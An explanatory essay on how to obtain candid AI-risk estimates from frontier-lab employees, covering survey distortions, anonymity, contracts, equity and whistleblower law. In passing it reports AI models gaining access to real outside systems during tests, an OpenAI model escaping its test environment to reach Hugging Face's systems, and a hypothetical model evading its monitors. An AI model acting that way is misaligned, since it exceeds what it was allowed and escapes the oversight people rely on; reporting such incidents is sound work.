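# Getting candid risk estimates from AI lab employees

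## What a candid risk estimate is and what distorts it

A risk estimate is candid when it matches what the person giving it actually believes. Frontier labs are the handful of companies that build the most capable AI systems, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Some of their staff think the technology could cause a catastrophe, up to and including human extinction, and a few put a number on the risk. Regulators, journalists and outside researchers want those numbers because the staff see things that outsiders don't. But they also have reason to doubt the numbers, because the same staff often own shares in the company, have signed contracts with it and hope to keep working in the industry.

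An exchange from September 2026 shows most of the difficulties in getting a candid risk estimate. Jacob Coxon, who had worked for three years at OpenAI and Anthropic on the first and largest stage of model training, resigned from Anthropic and publicly warned that both companies were gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems act as people intend, replied that Coxon was right. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans at ">10% within the next decade", as Maxwell reported in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (2026).

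### What insiders know

An insider is a current or former employee or contractor of a frontier lab with non-public knowledge of its systems or decisions. In *How useful is the information you get*, a post for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Buck ranks that knowledge by how much it matters. The top category covers how a lab trains its models to behave, what goes wrong, how staff deal with it and how the organisation reacts to bad news. Early knowledge of new models comes next. OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and kept its first reasoning model, o1, secret for ten months. Secrets about algorithms come last.

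Buck guesses that working at a lab would tell a well-connected outside researcher only about as much as seeing semi-public news and rumours 2.5 months early. The lab staff Buck asked gave a similar median. A reader without friends at the labs is probably further behind. Lab employees also lack some information, because labs keep secrets from their own staff and employees have to wait for news about other companies. ChatGPT's reception surprised even people who had worked on it. Some insiders told Buck that private information had moderately changed their view of the danger, while others said it had changed their view little.

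Buck expected the gap to widen if AI began to speed up one lab's own research, and a case from autumn 2026 shows how much information can stay inside a lab. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, spent 11 weeks examining whether this was happening at Anthropic, using internal performance data, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. METR could publish its main conclusion, that models were improving roughly twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. But METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative.

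A company can also keep its doubts private. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same document, it put its central estimate just below two and said this was more likely too high than too low, but added that a factor above two was plausible (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026). METR, which had read the private version, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An employee who had read the private version could honestly have been less sure than any outsider who had read only the public one.

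### Judgments, facts and allegations

Hubinger's figure is a risk judgment, meaning a person's own estimate of how likely a stated harm is. A disclosure of facts, by contrast, can be checked against evidence. For example, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained access to real outside systems during tests. The company found the fourth case, from January, only in August, among transcripts that an earlier search had missed. If an employee had found that transcript in February and taken it to a regulator, the regulator could have checked the claim by reading it. In an allegation of misconduct, the employee also claims that somebody broke a rule or a promise, for instance that managers knew of the break-in and hid it.

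A transcript can establish what a model did, but no document can settle a risk judgment in the same way. One employee's estimate of 10% is little evidence of what colleagues think, so methods for collecting judgments usually gather many answers and report them in aggregate. Who gives an estimate also matters more than who leaks a transcript, because a genuine transcript is the same evidence whoever leaks it. An estimate of 10% carries different weight coming from the head of alignment science than from someone in sales, and a method that hides names loses part of that information.

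The law separates them too. According to a California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis, the state's general whistleblower statute covers employees who have reasonable cause to believe that they are reporting a violation of law. For staff who handle critical safety risks, the state's 2025 AI law, *SB 53*, also covers information about a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, by the legal think tank LawAI, explains that the risk must be of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. LawAI worries that this high bar will deter people, because AI risks are new and probabilistic and nobody can say exactly what harm will follow.

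A bare number fits such laws even less well, since "I put this at 10%" contains no information about anything the lab has done. Under the standard in the *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) from AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in AI, a belief qualifies if a reasonable person of similar expertise would share it in equivalent circumstances. That standard works for a transcript but is hard to apply to a risk estimate, because two competent colleagues who have read the same test results can differ tenfold on the chance of disaster without either being unreasonable.

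### What the question has to fix

A usable question specifies the event, the time span and the conditions assumed. Hubinger's post gave an event (AI kills all humans) and a time span (the next decade) but no conditions. The opening of Maxwell's article adds a condition that is not in the post, "without proper safeguards", and the headline changes "more than 10%" to 10%.

The added condition can change the answer considerably. Suppose an insider thinks there is a 50% chance that adequate safeguards will arrive in time, and puts the risk of catastrophe at 2% if they do and 20% if they don't. This person should answer 11% when asked for the chance of catastrophe and 20% when asked for the chance without proper safeguards, even though their beliefs are the same. The time span also changes the answer. A steady risk of 1% a year comes to just under 10% over ten years and about 21% by 2050.

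When the event is loosely defined, respondents can choose what their estimate refers to. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, So8res (2026), a critic of the company, describes an interview in which Anderson Cooper asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. By this account, the closest Amodei came to answering was a remark about the "chance that things go wrong", which could cover anything from extinction to a bad product launch.

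A survey described in *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, from the think tank the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), worded its question better. IST defined a catastrophe as at least 10 million deaths and set the date at 2050. It found that 40% of respondents saw at least a 5% chance, though the survey was about national security and the respondents were not a sample of lab staff. That wording still loses information, because it groups a person at 5% with a person at 60%. The share of people above a threshold is not an average estimate, and reports of such surveys can easily confuse the two.

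### Four distortions

The simplest distortion is silence, when an insider has a view but doesn't share it. A contract may prevent them from speaking, or they may see nothing to gain. Insiders may also hold back only part of their view. Buck, who talks to lab researchers all the time, finds that those met through AI safety work usually say only what their employer would approve of.

Misreporting means giving an answer one does not believe, out of fear, loyalty or a wish to please. Coxon came close to accusing former colleagues of it, writing that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" and express fear in private. Nobody else can check this one person's account of those conversations, although Hubinger, who still worked at Coxon's former lab, publicly backed the larger claim that people building AI believe it could kill everyone. Outsiders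 often cannot tell whether a writer was under pressure to change the wording. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) noted that communications staff at both organisations had received the post before publication, and that the views were the author's own. The staff may not have asked for any changes. People can also overstate risk. Coxon felt obliged to deny that the talk of extinction was a marketing stunt, and a researcher on a worried team has some reason to say 20% while believing 5%.

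A motivated belief is sincere, but what the holder stands to gain or lose has shifted it. Experimenters have produced this effect with quite small payments. Someone whose savings are in the lab's shares has a reason to find the reassuring arguments convincing, and may then honestly report a 3% risk. Someone whose job and standing depend on the danger being real has the opposite incentive. Coxon said that Anthropic keeps racing because it fears that others would do so less responsibly. An employee may believe that rationale because it is sound or because it makes the job bearable, and no answer on a form will show which.

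Selection distorts a lab's overall risk estimate through whom the lab hires and who quits. Even if every employee is candid and clear-headed, their combined estimate will mislead anyone who takes it for the view of all well-informed people. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, writes of effective altruists, members of a movement long concerned with AI risk, alongside "IPO hopefuls" drawn by the stock market listing. The two groups probably arrived with different estimates. Carlsmith had led a team at the funder Open Philanthropy that studied, among other things, whether advanced AI would be dangerous, and such hires probably raise a lab's average. Departures like Coxon's lower it, so a poll of Anthropic's staff the day after that resignation would have shown a slightly lower average estimate even if nobody had changed their mind.

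Protecting respondents' identities can reduce silence and misreporting, because both come largely from fear of how someone will use the answer. Loyalty may still affect what people report. Protecting identities also doesn't correct motivated belief, because a person who arrived at 3% by wishful thinking will write 3% with or without a name attached. The sample still excludes people who quit and people the lab never hired.

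### The example lab

Suppose a lab has 400 safety-relevant staff, and 120 of them (30%) privately put the chance of an AI catastrophe above 10%. A researcher surveys all 400 with a clearly defined question. The worried staff are warier of the survey, so only 40% of them respond, compared with 60% of the others. That gives 48 worried respondents out of 216, or 22%. If a third of those 48 also deny their view, only 32 worried answers remain, and the survey result falls to 15%, half the true share.

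In general, let *p* be the true share of worried staff, *r*<sub>w</sub> and *r*<sub>o</sub> the response rates of the worried and the others, and *d* the fraction of worried respondents who deny it. Then

$$\text{share shown} = \frac{p\,r_w\,(1-d)}{p\,r_w + (1-p)\,r_o}$$

Raising the response rate does not by itself remove the bias, because the bias depends on the ratio between the response rates of worried employees and the others. If the researcher sends reminders until 60% of the worried and 90% of the others have answered, the overall response rate rises from 54% to 81%, but the survey still shows 22% of respondents as worried.

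The researcher sees only the share shown and the overall response rate, which are not enough to work out four unknowns. A lab where 15% of staff are worried and everybody answers honestly would produce the same 15%. Even if nobody had lied and the researcher knew it, the 48 worried answers would only narrow the true share to between 12%, if none of the 184 missing people are worried, and 58%, if all of them are.

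Better protection could move the result back up towards 30%, but no higher. Suppose that 40 other employees would also be above the 10% line if they owned no shares, and that 20 worried colleagues quit last year and the lab replaced them with people who are not worried. Without these two effects, the share would be 180 out of 400, or 45%, but even a flawless survey of today's staff would report 30%.

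### Anonymity, confidentiality and deniability

Forms of protection differ in whom the respondent has to trust. Under anonymity, nobody, including the collector, can link an answer to a person. This is hard to achieve in a group of 400 people, because someone's team, seniority and starting year may be enough to identify them. The collector also has to keep outsiders from filling in the form. AIWI says in the notes to its anonymous survey of staff at six labs that it relies on "verified entry points" tied to how it recruits people. The stricter such a check is, the closer the collector comes to having a list of respondents' names.

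Confidentiality requires more trust than anonymity because the collector can link an answer to a person but promises not to reveal the link. In a face-to-face interview, it is almost always the most a collector can promise. Keeping that promise may take precautions like those METR (2026) describes for guarding the secrets that labs share with it. METR sorts information into six levels. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it by codename. The same precautions could protect a respondent's name, though a court order or a careless colleague could still expose it.

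A recorded answer is deniable if it does not prove what the respondent believes or did, and even a named answer can be deniable. Suppose each respondent privately tosses a coin, ticks "above 10%" on heads whatever they think, and answers truthfully on tails. A tick beside someone's name then doesn't prove that they believe the risk is above 10%, but the random ticks make the estimate for the whole group less precise. An anonymous answer without deniability is safe only until someone works out who wrote it.

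### Candid and still wrong

None of this protection makes an estimate accurate. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026) objected to Hubinger's figure on the grounds that nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no established field has a record of predicting one, so the public mistakes the figure for expert measurement. Gold is right that there is no such record, and it will not build up quickly. Someone who estimates a 10% chance of catastrophe within a decade gives a 90% chance of none, and someone who estimates 1% gives 99%, so a decade without catastrophe would barely favour one estimate over the other. If extinction did happen, nobody would be left to check the estimates against it.

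Estimates on more ordinary questions can be checked, and the results are not very encouraging. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and thought the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of METR's own research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. Answers are calibrated if things given a 10% chance happen about one time in ten.

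Gold's objection still leaves one use for the numbers, which is learning about the lab itself. If 120 of a lab's 400 safety staff put the chance of catastrophe above 10%, a regulator learns that many of them are worried, even if all 120 have the figure wrong. This is particularly useful if the lab's executives have been telling the public that the staff are not worried.

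## Contracts, equity and whistleblower law at AI labs

Contracts, shares and career hopes all put pressure on lab employees. Some of these pressures only discourage them from sharing confidential facts. The bigger problem for anyone collecting estimates is pressure against stating even a bare opinion, such as "I put the chance of a catastrophe at 20%".

### Confidential facts

An NDA covers information such as test results, release dates and training methods. A bare number contains none of these, so an insider can usually state it without breaking the agreement, but the reasons behind it may be confidential. Suppose someone's estimate rose from 5% to 20% after an unreleased model evaded its monitors. They can publish the 20% but not the reason, so readers can't tell whether the estimate is well founded or reflects a gloomy mood. Occasionally the number itself could reveal confidential information.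 If half a team doubled its estimates in the same week, a competitor might guess that the team had seen something new.

Trade-secret law applies even to people who have signed nothing. It protects information that is valuable because competitors don't have it, so it doesn't cover an opinion about danger. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act gives immunity to a person who discloses a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only if the purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Someone who reveals a secret to show that lawful work is dangerous gets no immunity under that provision.

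Labs also look for people who leak. According to AIWI, OpenAI's security team built a custom version of ChatGPT with access to internal Slack messages, email and documents, and used it to work out which employees had seen information that later appeared in the news.

### The OpenAI exit agreements

Non-disparagement clauses apply to opinions. Whether they cover a risk estimate probably depends on how the question is worded. Putting the risk from AI in general at 20% by 2050 may not count as criticism of any company, whereas putting the risk from the lab's next model at 20% almost certainly does. A researcher can make the question safer for employees by asking about the whole industry, but then learns less about their lab.

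Until 2024, OpenAI combined such a clause with a threat to take back vested equity, meaning shares or similar rights that people had already earned. The journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, had seen the agreement that OpenAI gave to departing staff. It barred them for life from criticising the company, and even acknowledging that the agreement existed would breach it. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity. Departing staff had 60 days to decide whether to sign. OpenAI could also exclude former staff from the annual events that were their only chance to sell their equity.

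Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, had quit by 18 April 2024. According to *OpenAI Exodus*, he said he left because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time of AGI, roughly the point at which AI matches people at most intellectual work. He refused to sign, and AIWI puts the equity he risked by refusing at about $2 million, or 85% of his family's net worth. He risked it largely for the right to give an opinion, since the confidentiality obligations he had accepted on joining still prevented him from revealing everything.

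Piper's story appeared in May, and a day later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised and wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if someone refused to sign. OpenAI later told reporters that it had removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, attribute the change to press coverage and add that the law had offered Kokotajlo little protection. In June, Kokotajlo and 12 others signed the Right to Warn letter.

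The agreements also weakened the evidence that other former staff could provide. According to a count from the forum LessWrong, repeated by AIWI, the agreements had bound more than 500 former employees, of whom only five were publicly confirmed as released. An outsider who heard nothing from the rest could not tell whether they were satisfied with OpenAI or barred from criticizing it, because the agreement was itself secret. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* (2024) proposed, as a partial remedy, that former employees who were free to speak say so on a public list, so that readers could see whose silence might be involuntary. People also disagreed about how broadly to read a separate ban on "interference", and a departing employee with $2 million at stake would be wise to assume the broader reading. The post first described the ban as covering anything that might harm OpenAI's business,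 while the former OpenAI researcher Jacob Hilton argued that it only stopped people from stealing business relationships.

### What OpenAI's policy now covers

OpenAI published a three-page whistleblowing policy in October 2024 and replaced it with a much longer one on 12 January 2026. The new *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) defines an "AI Safety Concern" unusually broadly, as any good-faith concern that the company's technology could pose a risk of harm to customers, third parties or society, even if nobody has broken a law or a company rule. A risk estimate such as "I put it at 20%" would seem to qualify, provided the employee reasonably believes the matter needs more attention. OpenAI prohibits retaliation against people who raise such a concern inside the company or report it to an outside authority.

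When an employee raises a safety concern, OpenAI's Compliance team reviews whether the right people are deciding with enough information, but this is not a formal investigation. The team can then close the matter or pass it up as far as a board committee. This is a sensible way to treat a risk judgment, but it offers little to an employee who thinks the executives are well informed and reckless. The policy also contains no general protection for talking to journalists or researchers. In a post introducing it, OpenAI (2026) noted that current and former employees still may not reveal trade secrets, except in protected disclosures.

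AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) judged the new policy the most comprehensive published by any frontier lab. By its count, OpenAI had at least partly addressed 8 of the group's 13 recommendations. The main remaining weakness is enforcement. US technology companies usually employ people "at will", meaning they can dismiss someone without giving a reason, and an internal promise not to retaliate may not be enforceable in court.

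### Google DeepMind's clause

On 3 November 2026 the *Washington Post* reported that some of Google DeepMind's London staff have contracts that bar them from criticising Google, even after they leave. The newspaper had reviewed one contract and interviewed two current workers, who stayed anonymous because they feared retaliation, according to International Business Times' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026). Many DeepMind staff accepted the terms as a condition of getting the job, according to Wilkins's *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (2026), whereas OpenAI had presented its agreement to departing employees. Dozens of DeepMind staff joined an internal group to discuss the clauses.

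The dispute gained momentum when Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, resigned in October over Google's military contracts and then criticised the company publicly despite the clause. She had always been prepared to be dismissed, but told Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, that the risk of Google suing her "is different".

Google replied that it does not enforce the restriction against former employees and has changed its terms for new hires. Breese reports that an executive also told UK staff it is not enforced against people who leave. A spokesperson told the *Post* that Google has "always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility." But the company has not amended the old contracts, according to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*. One employee concluded that if the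 clause is unenforceable, it must be there to intimidate people.

That conclusion may be unfair, since a company can leave old wording in place out of inertia. But the wording still deters people. Google's assurance, as the press described it, covers former employees, so it doesn't protect a current employee considering giving a researcher a risk estimate under their own name. Google could also withdraw an assurance more easily than a signed amendment.

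### Pay, jobs and visas

Equity can discourage frank answers even when no contract clause restricts speech, because employees who lose their jobs normally lose their unvested shares. Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, cite self-reported data that put the median pay of Anthropic's engineers at about $557,000 a year, with 44–57% of it in equity. At the middle of that range, an engineer receives roughly $280,000 a year in equity. If three years' worth were unvested, dismissal would cost the engineer $840,000. Even a 2% chance that a frank answer leads to dismissal would then have an expected cost of nearly $17,000, and answering a survey brings no comparable benefit.

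A non-compete clause doesn't stop employees from speaking, but it makes it harder for them to find work if they lose their job for doing so. Some senior DeepMind researchers faced a full year of paid leave before they could join a competitor, according to TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025). They would lose touch with a field in which, one former employee said, a year is "forever". Google said its contracts were standard for the market and that it used non-competes selectively. California does not enforce such clauses, while the UK allows them if they are reasonable.

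A lab can punish frankness with a bad reference, even without a contract clause. The industry is so small that a hiring manager at one lab can easily ask a friend at another what a candidate was like to work with, and a private conversation leaves almost no evidence. Spouses in the San Francisco Bay Area often both work in AI, as LawAI points out, so one person's frankness can put two careers at risk. Many staff also depend on their employer for a US visa, so dismissal could force them to leave the country while they are still trying to bring a retaliation claim.

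Even an open dismissal is hard to interpret. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of objections to a risky product launch. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated and cited sex discrimination against a male employee, which the executive denies. Other employees can't know who is right, and the cautious ones will probably assume the firing was retaliation.

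### The companies' case for secrecy

The labs have good reasons to keep some things confidential. A one-page description of a training method that took years to find can be worth a great deal to a competitor. OpenAI also cites the implications of its technology for US national security. Some safety findings are dangerous to share, because a detailed account of how a model helped testers with a pathogen could help someone else make one. Confidentiality can also make staff more candid inside a lab, because they argue more freely when they trust colleagues not to quote them outside. OpenAI adds that safety concerns often take a lot of context to assess. An outsider who hears only a risk estimate of "20%" has very little of that context.

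OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies have used the trade-secret argument to lobby against laws with whistleblower protections, according to Drew in *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy*. The argument has some force there, since a disclosure to an agency can leak, but it does little to justify a lifelong ban on criticism. An opinion rarely reveals a training method, and an NDA already covers the cases where it would. Defamation law already covers damaging falsehoods. The company's remaining interest is its reputation, which is legitimate but a poor reason to keep people from hearing what staff believe about a danger to the public.

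### The law in December 2026

Whistleblower statutes override some of these contracts, though each covers only certain people, subjects and recipients.

| Law | Whom it protects | What they may report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk | Attorney General, federal authorities, a superior, or a covered colleague with authority to act |
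| California's general whistleblower statute | All employees | Violations of law, including SB 53 | Government agencies, a superior, or a colleague with authority to act |
| EU Whistleblower Directive, applied to the AI Act | Current and former staff, applicants, contractors, shareholders and others | Breaches of the AI Act | The company, national or EU authorities; the public in limited cases |
| UK Employment Rights Act 1996 | Employees and many contractors | Crimes, breaches of legal duty, dangers to health or safety, and some other wrongs | The employer, a lawyer or a designated regulator; others on stricter conditions |
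| SEC Rule 21F-17 | Anyone | Possible violations of securities law | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Staff of companies listed in the US, and of their contractors | Fraud, or violations of SEC rules | Federal agencies, Congress or a superior |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | Current and former employees and contractors | Violations of federal law involving AI, security flaws, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress or a superior |

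SB 53 applies to developers that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and it places heavier duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It is unclear exactly who its whistleblower protections cover. LawAI explains that they could extend to anyone who works on information security or be limited to the safety staff who deal with catastrophic risk, depending on how broadly the law is read. Early drafts also protected contractors and board members, but the final law does not, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*.

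The statute, as FindLaw reproduces it, also requires the danger to arise in one of three ways: a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control. The law therefore doesn't cover an employee whose 20% estimate comes mostly from criminals directing AI-run cyberattacks, however many people they expect to die. The state can fine an employer at most $10,000 per violation for retaliation, although the employee can also sue for damages.

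The EU Whistleblower Directive has explicitly covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. The Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so an employee who knows that a lab skipped the assessment can report a breach. The Directive also covers conduct that defeats the purpose of EU rules without strictly breaking them, so an employee who thinks an assessment was a formality may also be able to report it.

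SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to impede a person from contacting the SEC about a possible securities violation, for instance by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. In 2024, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses made no exception for such reports, according to Whistleblower Network News. OpenAI was not a listed company, but the same outlet noted that the SEC had already fined a privately held company under the rule. The rule doesn't compensate anyone for dismissal. The Supreme Court ruled in *Digital Realty* that the Dodd-Frank Act, the law behind the rule, protects people from retaliation only if they report to the SEC, so complaining inside the company is not enough.

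Sarbanes-Oxley protects internal complaints. It has covered the US staff of Alphabet and Meta for years, and Anthropic's since the company listed its shares in November 2026. The law concerns fraud, so it helps an employee who believes that a lab has misled its shareholders about danger, for example by telling them that its safeguards passed a test they had failed. It does not help someone who believes the company's filings are accurate but still thinks the work is too dangerous.

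The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a bill in the U.S. Congress, would provide for reinstatement and double back pay for whistleblowers, and employees could not sign these rights away. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025, and in June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Neither had become law by late August 2026, when Sayidali and colleagues urged Congress to improve them, and there seems to have been no vote since.

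### Dangerous but lawful work

Most US whistleblower law covers reports of rule-breaking. Sayidali and colleagues apply it to a recent incident in which an OpenAI model escaped from its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It is unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who saw the risk beforehand and warned a government body, because running a risky test is not obviously illegal.

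The gap is narrower in some places. New York protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if the danger threatens only one person. SB 53 fills part of the gap for covered employees, but its threshold is much higher. The federal bill would apply a standard like New York's nationwide, but the employee would have to show both a danger and a "failure to appropriately respond" to it. *AWPA Suggested Amendments* (2026), by AIWI and the think tank CARMA, proposes that Congress delete those words because they are undefined. The objection is strong for risk judgments, because a lab that read an employee's memo, held a meeting and carried on could argue that it had responded. The employee would then have to prove that the response was inappropriate.

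Whistleblower law may protect safety researchers less than other employees, because finding dangers is their job. Some states don't consistently protect "duty speech", Ganz and Koch's term for disclosures that an employee makes as part of normal work. An employer could argue that a researcher who told a manager the risk was 20% was only doing their job, and so wasn't protected.

A false public statement about a danger can be illegal even if the danger itself is lawful. SB 53 forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, although it excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Suppose all 120 worried employees at the example lab say in an internal survey that they are worried, and managers who have the results announce that almost nobody on the safety staff is. Any employee who has seen the survey could report the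 false statement to the Attorney General. The employee's own risk estimate would hardly matter, because the Attorney General could check the survey.

### "I put it at 20%" in three places

Suppose a safety employee at a lab tells an outside researcher, "I put it at 20%", and gives no reasons. The researcher publishes the remark with the employee's name, and the lab fires the employee. Whistleblower law would probably not help the employee in California, London or Dublin, though the reasons differ somewhat.

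In California, the employee has probably not broken an NDA, but the lab can dismiss an at-will employee without a breach. The general whistleblower statute does not apply, because the remark alleges no violation and a researcher is not a government agency. SB 53 doesn't require a violation, but the disclosure must describe a specific danger and go to one of the listed recipients. The federal bill would not change the result, since it does not protect disclosures to researchers or the press. Ganz and Koch don't recommend that US lawmakers protect public disclosure, because they know of no American precedent for it. If the same employee had sent the Attorney General test results for a particular model and explained why they indicated a risk of mass casualties, SB 53 might well have applied. But LawAI notes that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene if the lab has broken no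 law.

UK law is more favourable in that it covers dangers to health or safety whether or not anyone has broken a rule, but it may still not protect a bare estimate, such as a 20% chance of catastrophe. A contract term that tries to prevent a protected disclosure is void, so DeepMind's clause could not stop one. But the worker has to disclose information, and the Court of Appeal held in *Kilraine v Wandsworth* (2018) that this requires enough factual content to be capable of showing one of the listed wrongs, which a bare number almost entirely lacks. The information also has to tend to show that danger is "likely", and an appeal tribunal in *Kraus v Penna*, a case about breaches of legal duty, took that word to mean more probable than not. A lawyer could reply that a 20% chance of catastrophe is already a danger, even if the catastrophe itself is unlikely. Disclosures to a researcher must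 meet further conditions, which the law relaxes for exceptionally serious matters. Human extinction would presumably count as one, but the disclosure would still need enough factual content.

In Dublin, the employee could rely on the EU Directive if the remark concerned a breach of the AI Act, and Irish law also covers actions that endanger health or safety. Speaking to an outside researcher would probably count as public disclosure. According to the EU appendix to OpenAI's policy, the law may protect public disclosure if an earlier report brought no timely action, if the danger to the public is imminent or manifest, or if a report to the authorities would risk retaliation or the loss of evidence. A 20% chance of catastrophe over several decades is not obviously an imminent danger, and without reasons it is not a manifest one either. The employee would be much safer sending the evidence behind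 the 20% to a regulator, but then the researcher would not get the estimate.

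## Public statements, open letters and polls of lab staff

Some insiders share their views publicly despite having little legal protection. Very few have given a numerical estimate of the risk under their own name. Far more have signed open letters or answered polls, but these often reveal little about how likely the participants think a catastrophe is.

### Named estimates

Hubinger volunteered the estimate of more than 10% in a reply to Coxon on X, not in a survey, and so chose which event and time span it covered and when to give it. Hubinger also called the risk from present models low, as NDTV reported, and was worried about superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) arising once AI systems improve themselves. The estimate is therefore mostly a forecast about systems that nobody has built yet.

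Journalists can misreport even a short statement like this one. In the CNN report *'Gambling with our lives'*, Hadas Gold, Martin Goillandeau and David Goldman (2026) said that Hubinger put the chance "under 10%", the opposite of what Hubinger wrote.

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* collects figures from better-known people. Geoffrey Hinton, a neural network pioneer who used to work at Google, has estimated a 10–20% chance that AI causes human extinction. Elon Musk, founder of the lab xAI, has put the risk as high as 20%. Amodei said in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". That doesn't make him more pessimistic than Hubinger, because his figure could include many outcomes that most people survive. Axios adds that inside a lab, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. Someone who uses the number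 that way might have said 5% or 20% on another day, so small differences between named estimates probably mean little.

Other senior people avoid numbers. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, joined the company's board in the week of Coxon's resignation. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that he saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. One reader could take "meaningful" to mean 2% and another 40%. Christiano also expected humanity to lose control permanently if somebody builds superintelligence without better alignment, but he didn't estimate how likely anyone is to do so.

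Samuel Marks, who leads an Anthropic team working on AI oversight, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction or something similarly bad, possibly within a few years. He added that more senior employees are generally more concerned. If so, a poll of all staff would produce lower risk estimates than a poll of the leadership. But this is one person's impression, and Anthropic's most senior people include founders who left OpenAI over safety, so their concern may come more from their reasons for starting the company than from what they have seen since.

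People who volunteer an estimate are not a random sample of lab staff. An employee who puts the risk at 0.1% has little reason to announce it, and one who puts it at 40% might keep quiet after seeing the response to Hubinger's post, which many people treated as either a public relations blunder or fear marketing ahead of Anthropic's stock market listing.

### Open letters

Open letters represent more people than individual statements do, but they are vaguer. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed *A Right to Warn*, six of them anonymously, according to The Hill. The signatories asked AI companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks and to support a culture of open criticism. These requests concern the freedom to speak, so someone could support them while thinking that a catastrophe is very unlikely.

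*Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, was much bigger. Its signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI research. They did not ask for a slowdown yet, although CNN reported that they wanted the government to regulate the technology and slow its pace. A copy of the list saved on the day of publication (akrolsmir 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) has 1,134 signers, of whom 267 (24%) were anonymous, compared with 46% for *A Right to Warn*. The total had reached nearly 1,400 by September.

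More than a thousand signatures sounds like a large part of the industry, but these companies employ many thousands of people. thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, reproduces a count by Andrew Trask, who took staff numbers from LinkedIn:

| Company | Signers | Staff on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
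| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

These shares are rough, partly because the staff numbers include salespeople and recruiters as well as researchers. Google's share is probably too high, because the signers come from all over Google, including its cloud business, while the staff number seems to cover only DeepMind. The only lab thezvi found conspicuously missing from the letter was xAI.

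The differences between companies may also reflect how safe it was to sign. *A Right to Warn* criticised its signatories' employers. But Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier*, and both companies endorsed it, so an Anthropic employee who signed was agreeing with Amodei. This made it easier for worried staff to come forward, but loyalty also gave staff who weren't worried a reason to sign.

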